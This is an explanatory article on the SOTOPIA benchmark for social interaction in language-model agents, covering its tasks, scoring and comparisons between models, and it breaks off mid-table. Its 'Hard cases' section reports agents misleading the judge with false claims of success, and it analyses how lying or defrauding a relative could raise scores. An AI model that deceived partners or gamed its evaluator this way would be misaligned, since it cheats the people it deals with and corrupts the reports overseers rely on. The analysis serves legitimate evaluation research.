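# SOTOPIA and the evaluation of social and strategic communication in language-model agents

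## How a simulated social interaction test works

SOTOPIA is a simulated environment for testing how language models behave in social situations. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced it at Carnegie Mellon University, and many later benchmarks and training methods reuse its parts. The environment puts two participants in a situation, such as a sale or a road trip, and gives each a character to play and a private goal. They talk and act in turns. When they finish, a separate language model reads the whole exchange and rates how well each participant did.

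An *agent* here is a language model or a person playing one character. In *role-play*, the agent receives a written description of the character and produces what that character would say or do next. The *partner* is the agent that interacts with the one being tested. The *judge* is the language model that scores the finished interaction, and a *human rater* is a person who scores it using the same instructions.

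Because the method relies heavily on the judge, two statistics come up often. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (exactly together). Chance-corrected agreement, usually written κ (kappa), measures how much more often two raters agree than they would by chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement.

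Correlation and raw agreement can both overstate how closely raters match. A judge that scored everyone two points higher than the human raters did would correlate perfectly with them. Raw agreement can be high by chance when both raters give one answer most of the time. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models judge the same 240 conversations as pass or fail. The models agreed on 90.0% of them, but κ was 0.78. Since κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), these figures imply chance agreement of about 55%.

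### Reading about an interaction and taking part in one

Earlier tests of social understanding were reading exercises. *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) contains 37,588 multiple-choice questions about short descriptions of everyday events. In one, Alex has spilled the food she just prepared all over the floor, and the model has to pick what she will want to do next: taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. To make the wrong options sound natural, the researchers took many of them from correct answers to a different question about the same event. People got 84% right on a sample of the test questions, and the best model the researchers trained got 64.5% on the full set.

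Another kind of question, taken from developmental psychology, concerns false beliefs. Sally leaves her ball in a basket and goes out, and Ann moves it to a box. Sally should look in the basket when she returns, because she did not see the move. Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend *theory of mind*. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tried both kinds of question on GPT-3, a large OpenAI model of the time. It scored 55% on Social IQa. On computer-generated stories like the Sally and Ann one, it peaked at 60% on questions about what a character believes, compared with 90–100% on questions about where the object really was. These scores are now out of date, and Zhou and colleagues noted as early as 2023 that models were nearing the ceiling on some such tests.

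SOTOPIA targets a limitation of question-and-answer tests that harder questions would not remove. In these tests the text is fixed, one option is correct, and nothing the model writes can change the situation. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the model as a third-person observer of a finished story in a static test and an active participant in an interactive one. Interactive tests also replace accuracy over listed options with measures such as whether the participant achieved its goal.

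Zhou and colleagues' conference slides give the example of two friends camping on a cold night with one blanket. The owner's goal is to keep it, and the other friend's goal is to persuade the owner to share. In the sample dialogue, the friend asks for the blanket, and the owner says they are cold too. The friend then suggests sharing, but the owner says they would not be comfortable that close, so the friend gives up and puts on more clothes. A multiple-choice question about this scene, such as "How does the friend feel?", would be trivial, but the friend fails to get the blanket even though both campers understand each other.

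Zhou and colleagues reported one case suggesting that static benchmarks and simulated interactions can rank models differently. Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on several static language benchmarks, but in SOTOPIA it averaged 5.38 out of 10 for achieving its goals, against 6.45 for GPT-3.5. The researchers read the transcripts and found that Llama-2 often dropped its persona, failed to move the conversation forward or did not respond to what its partner had said. They guessed, but did not test, that it had received less training on human feedback. The case is only suggestive, because the static benchmarks covered general language ability rather than social reasoning in particular.

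Gong and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, using each model as its own baseline. They took four techniques that raise scores on static theory-of-mind tests, applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B and three to GPT-4o (the fourth could not be applied to it), and then measured the altered models in multi-turn conversations. No technique produced a statistically significant improvement on mathematics, coding or document editing with a simulated user, and one lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on physics questions by 6.55 points. Some of the techniques modestly improved performance in counselling and emotional-support conversations. Gains on static tests therefore do not always carry over into conversation.

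*GroupToM-Bench* (2026) surveys the field and describes a shift from static stories to interactive settings with *information asymmetry*, meaning that each participant knows things the other does not. SOTOPIA is part of this shift, and most of its design serves to create that asymmetry in a controlled way.

### Building the tasks

Zhou and colleagues combined characters, relationships and scenarios from separate pools to create many varied situations without writing each one by hand. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, drafted all three pools, and the researchers checked and corrected the drafts.

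The character pool has 40 members: 20 men, 18 women and 2 nonbinary people, aged 21 to 63. Each profile contains a name, age, gender, pronouns and occupation. It also lists Big Five personality traits such as extraversion and neuroticism, moral values such as loyalty or fairness, personal values such as security or achievement, and one of four decision-making styles. GPT-4 then added a piece of public information and a secret that the character wants nobody to know. For example, Sasha Ramirez is a 42-year-old police officer who is outgoing yet anxious, values hedonism and authority, and makes decisions by logic. Her secret is that she once covered up for her brother. The researchers relied on GPT-4 to make the attributes fit together and corrected the profiles where they didn't, such as one that gave a nonbinary character the pronouns he/him.

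The profiles exist because the best way to reach a goal depends on the partner. Zhou and colleagues give the example of asking a romantic partner to stop texting during a video call. An appeal to good manners may work with a partner who values conformity, while saying that the texting hurts may work better with one who is caring and reads feelings well.

Each pair of characters is either family, friends, romantic partners, acquaintances or strangers. For every type except strangers, GPT-4 proposed a relationship based on the two profiles, and the researchers corrected it by hand. The paper reports sampling 90 pairs for this step but lists 120: 31 family, 30 friend, 30 romantic and 29 acquaintance. It lists another 30 pairs of strangers separately. The relationship determines how much of the partner's profile an agent can read.

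| Relationship | What an agent can read about its partner | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Family, friends, romantic partners | The full profile apart from the secret | Secret, social goal |
| Acquaintances | Name, occupation, pronouns, public information | The rest of the profile, social goal |
| Strangers | Nothing | The full profile, social goal |

An agent cannot see its partner's secret or social goal, however close their relationship is. It can learn them only if the partner reveals them in conversation.

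A *scenario* is the shared situation in which the characters meet, and each scenario comes with two *social goals*, one for each character. The researchers made the 90 scenarios in two ways. For 60 of them, they gave GPT-4 short vignettes from older datasets: 20 from Social Chemistry (a collection of everyday moral judgements), 20 from the reading test Social IQa, 10 from the bargaining dataset Deal-or-no-Deal and 10 from NormBank, which records what people consider acceptable in which setting. They prompted GPT-4 to find a point that the two sides might disagree on at first and would have to work out together.

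The other 30 scenarios came from CraigslistBargains, which contains negotiations over second-hand goods, and MutualFriends, in which two people try to discover whom they both know. The researchers filled in a template with the item and the price and used GPT-4 only to smooth the wording, so little needed fixing by hand. The buyer's target price came from the dataset. To set the seller's target, they divided the listed price by 1 + *m*, where *m* is a random markup, so a $100 listing with a markup of one ninth gives a target of $90. The paper describes the draw as exponential with rate 0.5. Taken literally, this would make the average markup 2 and put most sellers' targets below half the listed price, but in one of the paper's sample episodes the seller of a $650 phone has a target of $610. Either the description is loose or the sample is unusual. The draw matters somewhat because it determines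 whether any price can satisfy both buyer and seller.

The researchers then manually checked that every scenario and its goals were plausible, natural and gender-neutral, and that any constraint on the characters' relationship made sense. For example, a family dinner requires the characters to be relatives, but a search for mutual friends at a party does not. The researchers discarded scenarios whose constraints fit fewer than five pairs of characters. They also avoided goals that gave the agent a specific tactic, so a goal could mention offering financial benefits but not buying the other person a bubble tea. This validation removed about 10% of the scenarios.

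For each of the 90 scenarios, the researchers sampled five suitable pairs of characters. A *task* consists of one scenario, one pair and each character's goal. This gives 450 tasks, which most later papers still use.

GPT-4 wrote the material, played characters in it and, in the original experiments, judged the results. Zhou and colleagues say that social stereotypes in GPT-4 might affect its scores. Stereotypes could also have shaped the scenes of everyday life, which GPT-4 drafted in 2023 and a handful of researchers edited.

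### An episode, turn by turn

An *episode* is one complete run of a task. Before every turn, the software hands the acting model a prompt with the scenario, its own character and goal, whatever it may know about the partner, and everything that has happened so far. The model replies with a single action. There are five types:

- speak, with the words to say
- communicate without words, for example smile and nod
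- act physically, for example play music or call the emergency services
- do nothing, to stay silent or let the other side finish
- leave, which ends the episode

The agents always take turns. An episode ends when one of them leaves or after 20 turns, a limit the researchers chose because people could normally finish most of the tasks within it. Human players use a chat interface with much the same content as the model's prompt. In the experiments that paired people with GPT-4, the people did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model.

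The researchers set the models playing characters to a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how random the word choice is) to encourage varied behaviour, and the judge to 0 to keep its scores stable. A single episode is therefore only one of many possible conversations on the same task. The result also depends on which character a model plays, since the two characters have different goals and one of them speaks first. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) runs every task twice when the partner is GPT-4o to balance the speaking order, so its 450 tasks produce 900 episodes.

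Afterwards, the judge reads the full transcript. The judge and the human raters receive both characters' profiles and goals, including everything the agents could not see about each other. The judge writes out its reasoning and gives each agent seven ratings. Researchers most often quote the rating for how fully the agent achieved its social goal.

### The same thing as a game

Zhou and colleagues also formally describe an interaction in SOTOPIA as a *mixed-motive Markov game*, using terms from reinforcement learning (training by reward). "Mixed-motive" means that the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything relevant to what happens next. The underlying framework, a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, describes several players who each act on an incomplete view of a shared state.

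Call the history of all actions before step *t* hₜ. The state at step *t* is the task together with hₜ. With *N* players, player *i* acts whenever *t* and *i* leave the same remainder on division by *N*, which for *N* = 2 just means taking turns. The player does not see the whole state. Its observation consists of

oᵢ,ₜ = (scenario, own profile, own goal, visible part of the partner's profile, hₜ).

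The player whose turn it is then chooses an action aₜ, and the environment appends it to the record, so that hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ). This update is deterministic. Players strictly alternate turns, but they can pass by doing nothing, so a long enough episode can reproduce any conversation in which people speak one at a time. It cannot reproduce interruptions or people talking over each other.

SOTOPIA gives each player a vector of rewards Rᵢ = (rᵢ₁, …, rᵢ₇), with one entry for each rating, whereas a standard game of this kind gives each player a single number. Two vectors can't always be ranked. A seller who gets an extra $20 from a friend but sours the friendship has done better on money and worse on the relationship, so judging who did better overall requires deciding how many points the friendship is worth. SOTOPIA handles this by using the plain average of the seven numbers as the *overall score*.

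The environment's transition rule only keeps a record of what happens. If an agent plays music, the program adds a line of text to the history, but it doesn't simulate a music player that could turn out to be broken. It doesn't simulate money or goods either. Unlike in chess, where the rules determine who has won, no rule computes the reward from the state, so the result of an episode depends entirely on how the judge interprets the transcript.

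### The antique chair

In one of the paper's examples, a person is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100, and another person is interested in it. Both agents' prompts include this scenario. The buyer's prompt adds the goal of buying the chair for $80, and the seller's adds the goal of selling it for $90.

The buyer's target is a price of at most $80 and the seller's is at least $90, so no price meets both. At $80, the seller falls $10 short, and at $85, each agent misses by $5. Their shortfalls add up to $10 at any price between the two targets, so the agents can only negotiate how to split it. If they fail to agree, the chair is not sold and neither gets anything.

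Neither agent can see that no price meets both targets, because the buyer sees only $100 and $80 and the seller sees only $100 and $90. If the seller's target were $70, the buyer's prompt would be the same, but any price from $70 to $80 would satisfy both sides. Because of this information asymmetry, the buyer can find out which situation it is in only by talking to the seller, who has a reason not to be frank. A model that read both goals could compare the targets immediately, and experiments that remove the private information in this way show how much it matters.

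The agents' relationship affects what else they know about each other. If they are strangers, the buyer knows only what the scene reveals about the seller. If they are friends, the buyer can also read the seller's personality, values and decision-making style and tailor the offer to them, but the $90 stays hidden.

The goals are also ambiguous. "Buy the chair for $80" sets a target but doesn't specify how much missing it by $5 should lower the score. The template for the CraigslistBargains scenarios is more explicit, with a penalty for a price significantly worse than the target and a bonus for beating it, but it doesn't define "significantly" with a number. The judge has to decide whether a sale at $85 is a decent compromise for both sides or a failure for both.

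### From one paper to a shared platform

SOTOPIA appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, and its developers distribute the code as an open Python package of the same name that installs with one command. The configuration sets the model for the judge and for each of the two agents separately, so anyone can swap in a new model and rerun the old tasks. New characters and scenarios are records with the fields described above. The developers' repositories at sotopia-lab also include Sotopia-π, their 2024 method for training agents inside the environment.

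*SOTOPIA-S4* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2025) later changed the environment by adding a web interface for people who do not program, group conversations, a mode in which agents need not wait for their turn, and ratings that users can define. One demonstration is a job negotiation in which each salary and start date is worth a fixed number of points.

YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTOPIA-TOM* that the 2023 software broadcasts the same message to everyone at each turn. This is harmless between two agents, but in a larger group it prevents one agent from telling another something in confidence. Their extension adds direct messages and gives each agent its own view of the conversation. They use it for 160 workplace scenarios in which three to five agents hold different confidential facts. Kang and colleagues kept the two-agent format but adapted SOTOPIA situations into 180 coordination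 problems with a new test of success, in which a program checks whether the agreed plan satisfies both agents' private conditions.

Other researchers have used the 450 tasks unchanged to evaluate training methods. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) reports results on all 450, with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the judge. In *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that looks up strategies from past conversations. They ran it in both roles of every task, for 900 configurations, and had two newer models score the results. The strategies raised the average goal score by 0.596 points under one judge and 0.481 under the other.

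SOTOPIA's tasks have stayed the same since 2023, but the judges and partners used with them have changed, and an agent's score depends on both. *SocialRL* (2026) reports that on SOTOPIA-Hard, the subset of tasks hardest for GPT-4, the same trained agent had an average goal score of 6.92 out of 10 when its partner was the small model Qwen2.5-7B and 4.34 when its partner was GPT-5.5. SOTOPIA goal scores from different papers can therefore be safely compared only if the partner and the judge are the same.

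## The seven ratings and what they leave out

Zhou and colleagues used several ratings in their scoring scheme, SOTOPIA-Eval, because people rarely pursue only one aim. Someone who asks a friend for a favour also wants to keep the friendship, and may have money or a secret to protect. The judge gives each agent a whole number for each of the seven ratings.

| Rating | Range | What the judge must decide | What 0 means |
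|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far did the agent achieve its social goal? | Minimal achievement |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Did the agent act naturally and in character? | Not believable |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Did the agent learn anything new and important to it? | Nothing learned |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | What did the agent want to hide, and did it succeed? | Nothing revealed |
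| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Did the agent break any moral rules or laws? | No violation |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Did the agent's relationship with its partner, or its own reputation, get better or worse? | No change |
| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | Did the agent gain or lose money, goods or longer-term prospects such as a job? | No gain or loss |

The scales for secret and social rules have a maximum of zero because Zhou and colleagues treat keeping secrets and following rules as a baseline for every agent. A seller who volunteers that the chair has a cracked leg therefore gets the same zero for social rules as a seller who never faced a moral choice. On the scales for relationship and financial benefits, zero means that nothing changed.

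### How the judge reaches a number

For each rating, the judge writes its reasoning before its score. Language models generate text in order, so the reasoning can influence the score only if it comes first. For goal completion, the judge restates the agent's goal and discusses how far the agent achieved it. For believability, it checks whether the agent was confused about its own identity, repeated others for no reason or was too polite for the context, and then whether its actions fitted its personality and values. For the secret rating, it first decides what the agent wanted to hide, which can be an intention or a fact.

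*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of the prompt in which the judge returns all seven ratings for both agents in one reply, with goal completion last. The judge therefore scores goal completion after writing six other assessments of the same agent, and a negative one could affect the goal score.

The questions given to human raters came with worked examples that show how Zhou and colleagues meant the scales to work. A relationship score of 5 is for a change as large as strangers becoming best friends, and −5 is for people who will never speak again. Reaching an agreement is worth only 0 or 1. Learning a used car's mileage, condition and maintenance history matters to a buyer but does not merit a 10 for knowledge. A −10 for social rules means a felony, so a character who takes more than his fair share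 when dividing possessions should not get −8, and impoliteness should lower the score only slightly. A pizza is worth 1 point of material benefit. If a character has to pay for an ambulance, raters should count the bill and ignore the medical care, because health is not a material gain.

The GPT-4 prompt that Zhou and colleagues print includes the questions and ranges but not these examples. They also tried telling GPT-4 what each band of scores means, such as −5 to −3 for a relationship, but this did not bring its ratings closer to people's.

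Some questions are looser or narrower than the definitions behind them. Zhou and colleagues' definition of social rules includes manners, such as not speaking loudly in a library, but the prompt mentions only moral rules and laws. They define knowledge as the ability to actively acquire information, but the judge only has to decide what the agent learned and whether it was new and important. A buyer whose seller volunteers everything can therefore score as well as one who asks good questions.

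### Scoring the antique chair

In the chair sale, the listed price is $100, the buyer wants to pay $80 and the seller wants $90. Suppose they are strangers, and the buyer politely asks about the chair's age and condition. In one ending, they settle on $85. In the other, the seller won't go below $90, so the buyer says $80 is the limit and leaves. The buyer's scores below are illustrations based on the worked examples for human raters, not scores from a real judge.

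| Rating | Sale at $85 | Walk-out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 6 | 1 | The sale misses the target by $5; the walk-out earns a point for effort |
| Believability | 9 | 9 | The buyer bargains naturally in both endings |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | The buyer learns the chair's age and condition |
| Secret | 0 | −1 | The buyer reveals its limit before leaving |
| Social rules | 0 | 0 | Nobody lies, insults anyone or breaks the law |
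| Relationship | 1 | 0 | An agreement between strangers is worth at most 1 |
| Financial and material benefits | 1 | 0 | The buyer gets the chair for $15 less than the listed price |
| **Overall score** | **2.86** | **1.71** | The sum divided by seven |

Several of these numbers are debatable. A strict judge might give the sale 2 for goal completion and a lenient one 8, a difference that changes the overall score by 0.86. It is also unclear whether a price limit counts as a secret. The seller's financial score is even harder to judge, because he receives $85 but gives up a chair, and the scenario does not specify what the chair is worth to him.

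Believability accounts for 9 of the 20 points in the sale and 9 of the 12 in the walk-out. An agent that talks naturally but fails to get what it wants keeps more than half of its overall score.

### Taking the overall score apart

Because the overall score is a plain average, GPT-4's ratings in the 2023 experiments, in the order social rules, secret, financial benefits, relationship, knowledge, goal completion and believability, give

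(−0.07 − 0.14 + 0.81 + 1.94 + 3.73 + 7.62 + 9.28) / 7 = 23.17 / 7 = 3.31.

The overall score can range from −30/7 (about −4.29) to 40/7 (about 5.71), so it is not a mark out of 10.

The overall score is the average of the seven ratings, and every scale is ten points wide, so no single rating can move it by more than 10/7, or 1.43. The worst possible rule violation, such as a felony, lowers the overall score by 1.43, the same amount an agent gains by raising its goal score from 0 to 10. If GPT-4 had received the lowest rule rating in every episode and kept its other averages, its overall score would have been 1.89. That is slightly higher than the 1.87 averaged by MPT-30b-chat, the weakest of the four models that Zhou and colleagues tested, which broke almost no rules.

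The ratings for secrets and social rules contributed almost nothing to the differences between these models, since nearly all the averages were close to zero. GPT-4's seven averages add up to 10.09 points more than MPT-30b-chat's. Goal completion accounts for 3.52 of those points and believability for 3.11, while secrets and social rules together account for −0.05. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), which tests agents over long series of interactions, concentrates on believability and goal completion because the other five ratings varied little. But an average near zero can include rare, serious failures. GPT-4's −0.07 for social rules could come from a score of −1 in one of every 14 episodes or −10 in one of every 143.

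Small differences in these ratings can still reverse a ranking. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, compared several methods on Google's Gemma4-26B. Without any of them, the model scored 7.76 on goal and 3.67 overall. With MetaMind, which has the model reason about what its partner is thinking, the goal score fell to 7.54 but the overall score rose to 3.70, mainly because the secret rating improved from −0.60 to −0.13.

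The two scores can even rank agents differently. Wang and colleagues trained one agent to answer directly and another to analyse its partner's intentions first. The second agent had a higher goal score, 8.71 against 8.55, but a lower overall score, 3.42 against 3.79, so its other six ratings must have been about 2.75 points lower in total. The goal scores alone don't show this drop. In *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery*, Gong and colleagues use the goal score as their main result and the overall score as a supplement.

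*ALSO* (2026), a method for adapting an agent's strategy as it interacts, converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 before averaging. Because all seven original scales are equally wide, the new score is (7 × overall + 30) / 70. GPT-4's 3.31 becomes 0.76, and every ranking stays the same. Giving serious violations more influence would require unequal weights or a rule that a serious enough violation fails the whole episode.

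Overall scores are also hard to compare across papers because some papers describe the financial scale differently. Wang and colleagues and *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* both give its range as 0 to 10. The lowest and highest possible overall scores would then be −25/7 and 45/7, instead of −30/7 and 40/7. If a judge also used 5 as the neutral point, every overall score would rise by 0.71. The differences between agents are often much smaller. Wang and colleagues report 3.87 for their trained Qwen2.5-7B agent and 3.76 for GPT-4o, with each model playing both sides.

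The mismatch is probably only in the description. The judge prompt that Wang and colleagues print still has the range −5 to 5. *Enhancing Social Intelligence* repeats their description in nearly the same words and lists the same scores for many of the models, so it may have copied the mistake. *Sotopia-RL* (2025), *ALSO* and Dai and colleagues all give −5 to 5. Dai and colleagues also publish all seven ratings, so readers can check their average. For their method on Qwen2.5-7B, the ratings add up to 26.58, which divided by seven gives the 3.80 they report. Readers cannot run this check on a paper that publishes only the goal and overall scores.

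### Hard cases

Telling a secret can be the right thing to do because, as Zhou and colleagues note, it can build trust. In one of their examples for human raters, a character named Eli admits to a secret affair. They endorse a rater's judgement that his honesty helped the relationship, but the same confession is a failure under the secret rating. The relationship score can rise by at most 5 points from neutral, while the secret score can fall by 10, so revealing a critical secret lowers the overall score unless it also raises another score, such as goal. Their 2025 description of the secret rating for SOTOPIA-S4 includes a balance between privacy and selective disclosure that builds trust, but the original instructions to the judge contain no such exception.

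Lying can also raise an agent's overall score. Suppose the chair buyer invents a rival offer of $75 and the seller agrees to $80. The buyer has fully achieved its goal, and the relationship is unharmed because the seller doesn't know about the lie. Only the social rules rating is likely to fall, and only if the judge recognises the lie, which is difficult when neither the transcript nor the profiles show whether the rival offer exists. Even if the judge gives −3 for the lie, a goal score of 10 instead of 6 leaves the buyer's overall score 0.14 higher than in the honest sale at $85.

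Agents can score high on goals while breaking social rules. *AURA* (2026), a design for agents that try to uncover needs people have not stated, reports average scores of 9.5 for goals and −2.13 for social rules across 36 simulated conversations. The violations lowered the overall score by only 0.30. The averages do not show whether the agents broke rules to reach their goals or for unrelated reasons.

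An agent may also mislead the judge instead of its partner. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, for example, agents repeated that the goal had been achieved or summarised an agreement that the two sides had never made. The judge has to detect this from the transcript alone.

Even an excellent negotiator gets a low score if the goal is unreachable. Under the instructions for human raters, an unmet goal gets 0, but effort or partial progress earns some points, which softens the penalty slightly. A buyer who correctly works out that no deal is possible and leaves politely may still get the same 1 or 2 as a buyer who bargains badly with a flexible seller. Other goals, such as reaching a target price and then getting the lowest price possible, have no clear upper limit. It still makes sense to compare models on the same tasks, but GPT-4's average goal score of 7.62 does not mean that it achieved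 76% of its goals.

The judge also doesn't assess whether a goal is worth achieving. Imagine an agent whose goal is to trick an elderly relative out of their savings. If it succeeds without the relative noticing, it might get 10 for its goal, 9 for believability, 2 for knowledge, 5 for financial benefits, −10 for social rules and 0 for the rest, which averages to an overall score of 2.29. An agent that abandons the plan and has a pleasant chat might get 7 for believability, 2 for knowledge, 1 for relationship and 0 for the rest, which averages 1.43. Zhou and colleagues warn that models which learn to persuade could manipulate people, and they chose a licence intended to prevent misuse. But their overall score can still be higher for an agent that carries out a harmful goal than for one that abandons it.

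Some scenarios involve no money, such as two friends choosing what music to play. Raters then give 0 for financial benefits, which is a neutral rating but reduces the highest possible overall score from 5.71 to 5.00. This doesn't matter when two models play the same tasks, but it does when comparing how well one model handles sales and family arguments, because the sales have a higher maximum score.

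### Commonsense and strategy have no rating

None of the seven ratings directly measures social commonsense or strategic communication. Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 struggled with both on the hardest tasks, based on their reading of transcripts and on its goal scores, which were lower than people's.

On the same hard tasks, GPT-4 averaged 9.25 for believability and a perfect 0 for social rules. An agent that badly misreads a situation is likely to sound odd or cause offence, so poor commonsense might be expected to lower these ratings. Either GPT-4's commonsense was better than Zhou and colleagues thought, or the ratings miss the kind of mistake they had in mind.

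A low goal score can have many causes. A buyer that overpays may have misread the seller, revealed its limit too early, given in out of politeness or faced a seller that would never have accepted less. Transcripts help separate these causes. Zhou and colleagues saw GPT-4 sometimes open the bargaining at its own target price, so that any concession pushed the final price above the target. This is a strategic mistake, but a few chosen transcripts cannot establish how often GPT-4 makes it.

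## Goal completion and the gap between models and people

A high or low goal score can reflect the agent's skill, the partner's behaviour or the difficulty of the goal. A buyer who gets an antique chair for $80 may have bargained well, but the seller may have given in at the first request or had a hidden target of only $70. A comparison can isolate the effect of one factor by changing it and keeping the other two fixed.

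### The 2023 ranking

In their first comparison of models, Zhou and colleagues ran every pairing of four models on the 450 tasks and averaged each model's scores over its partners, so all four faced the same tasks and partners. GPT-4 judged every episode, and human raters scored a sample.

| Model | Goal score from the judge | Goal score from human raters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 7.30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.45 | 5.19 |
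| Llama-2-70b-chat | 5.38 | 4.27 |
| MPT-30b-chat | 4.10 | Left out as too weak |

These results are dated, since much stronger models have replaced all four. The judge's scores and the raters' scores put the models in the same order, but the gaps between models differed. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 1.17 points in the judge's scores and by 2.11 in the raters'. Part of that difference may come from the sample, because people rated only 180 of the conversations between models. The rest would mean that the judge scored the weaker models more generously.

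The overall averages don't show how much a model's score depended on its partner. When Zhou and colleagues broke the scores down by pairing, they found that a weak model lowered the score of whichever model it was talking to. In one episode, GPT-4 and Llama-2 had to find a friend they had in common. GPT-4 asked Llama-2 about its friends and pointed out that it had not answered, but Llama-2 still didn't answer. Both failed the task, although only Llama-2 had played badly. Most SOTOPIA scenarios need some cooperation, so one unresponsive participant can cause both to fail.

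A very weak partner can also hide differences in skill. Llama-2 generally scored below GPT-3.5, but not when the partner was MPT-30b-chat. If the conversation breaks down no matter what the agent does, a more skilled agent is unlikely to score much higher.

### When a weak partner helps

A weak partner can lower or raise an agent's goal score. A buyer, for example, may score low because the seller loses track of the conversation and no sale is made, or high because the seller follows the conversation but concedes too easily. *SocialRL* includes examples of both. It tests OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and several small open models against four different partners, repeating each pairing five times, with DeepSeek-v4-flash as the judge. The table gives goal scores on SOTOPIA-Hard for GPT-5.5 and three of the small models before any social training.

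| Agent | Partner: Qwen2.5-7B | Partner: Qwen3-8B | Partner: Qwen3.5-35B | Partner: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.49 | 8.77 | 7.75 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.51 | 6.12 | 6.52 | 6.58 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.14 | 5.51 | 5.57 | 7.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.38 | 4.03 | 4.58 | 4.18 |

GPT-5.5 averaged 7.99, but it scored 8.77 with Qwen3-8B as its partner and only 6.95 with a copy of itself. It did better with itself on a different set of tasks, 259 test scenarios from Sotopia-π in which the judge marks each goal as achieved or not. There, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 57.0% of episodes with Qwen2.5-7B and 78.9% with itself.

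The two sets differ in ways that could explain the reversal. On the Sotopia-π scenarios, the judge counts a success only if it can quote the partner clearly agreeing, so the agent fails if its partner is vague. SOTOPIA-Hard may also contain more direct conflict, where a strong partner is an obstacle. *SocialRL* does not distinguish between these explanations.

Whether two models look equal can depend on their partner. With GPT-5.5 as the partner, Gemma-3-4B, which has about four billion parameters, scored 7.05 for goal completion. GPT-5.5 itself scored 6.95 with the same partner, a difference within the variation between repeats. With Qwen2.5-7B as the partner, the two models were 3.35 points apart. A researcher who used only GPT-5.5 as the partner could conclude that the small model pursues goals just as well, though the relationship ratings with that partner suggest otherwise. Gemma-3-4B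 averaged −0.12 and GPT-5.5 averaged 2.28.

The same table roughly indicates whether GPT-5.5 succeeds at its partner's expense. Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.38 against a copy of itself and 4.18 against GPT-5.5, a drop of 1.20 points. Qwen3-8B scored higher against GPT-5.5 (6.58) than against a copy of itself (6.12), even though GPT-5.5 got its best score in that pairing. If every hard task were a fixed sum to divide, like the $10 in the chair sale, the two sides could not both have gained. This reasoning assumes that each model played both characters about equally often.

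### Choosing the hard tasks

Some goals are out of reach for any agent. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines a SOTOPIA-Hard task in which one character invites another on a weekend trip. The original invitation failed under every method the paper tested. The methods still earned different goal scores, and the most successful one more often got the partner to agree to a later trip or a next step in planning it.

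Zhou and colleagues wanted tasks that were hard for GPT-4 but left room to do better. For each task they estimated the best result that any of the models could be expected to get and the worst result that GPT-4 could be expected to get:

difficulty = (average for all models + 3 standard deviations) − (average for GPT-4 − 3 standard deviations)

The standard deviation measures how far scores spread around their average. The paper caps both estimates at the ends of the rating scale. It uses averages and standard deviations instead of the actual highest and lowest scores so that one unusual episode can't determine the result. It then selects the 20 tasks with the largest gap. The paper calls the quantity a "reward" without saying which rating it uses, so the invented examples below use goal scores.

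| Invented task | All models: average, spread | Estimated best | GPT-4: average, spread | Estimated worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 succeeds reliably | 7, 1 | 10 | 8, 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 is erratic | 5, 2 | 10 (cut from 11) | 6, 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Nobody succeeds | 2, 0.5 | 3.5 | 2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The formula selects the second task but not the third, even though GPT-4's average is far lower on the third. This is sensible for a benchmark meant to show room for improvement, since an impossible goal reveals little about skill. But it means that a task can count as hard because GPT-4's scores on it vary widely, and the estimates of that variation are shaky. If each pairing ran once per task in each order, GPT-4 had only eight performances per task. Zhou and colleagues found that the selected tasks were generally hard for the other models too.

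Later papers use the name SOTOPIA-Hard for a larger set. Chen and colleagues count 14 scenarios with five pairs of characters each, which makes 70 tasks. They run each task three times with the model in each role, for a total of 420 episodes per method. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* runs the same 70 tasks once each. *SocialRL* also counts 14 scenarios, but it describes them as chosen for conflict, ambiguous intentions and subtle norms, and doesn't mention the formula.

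Most likely, the original 20 tasks came from 14 different scenarios, and later researchers added the other pairs of characters for each one. If so, the 50 added tasks never passed the difficulty test, and the larger set is probably somewhat easier for GPT-4 than the original. Five tasks share each scenario and its goals, so the 70 tasks are also less varied than they might seem, and a single unusual scenario accounts for 7% of the average.

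### People against GPT-4

Zhou and colleagues then asked people to play the 20 hard tasks. They collected 20 episodes between two people and 40 between a person and GPT-4. Both the GPT-4 judge and human raters scored the episodes.

| Player | Partner | Goal score from the judge | Goal score from human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | A person | 4.85 | 5.25 |
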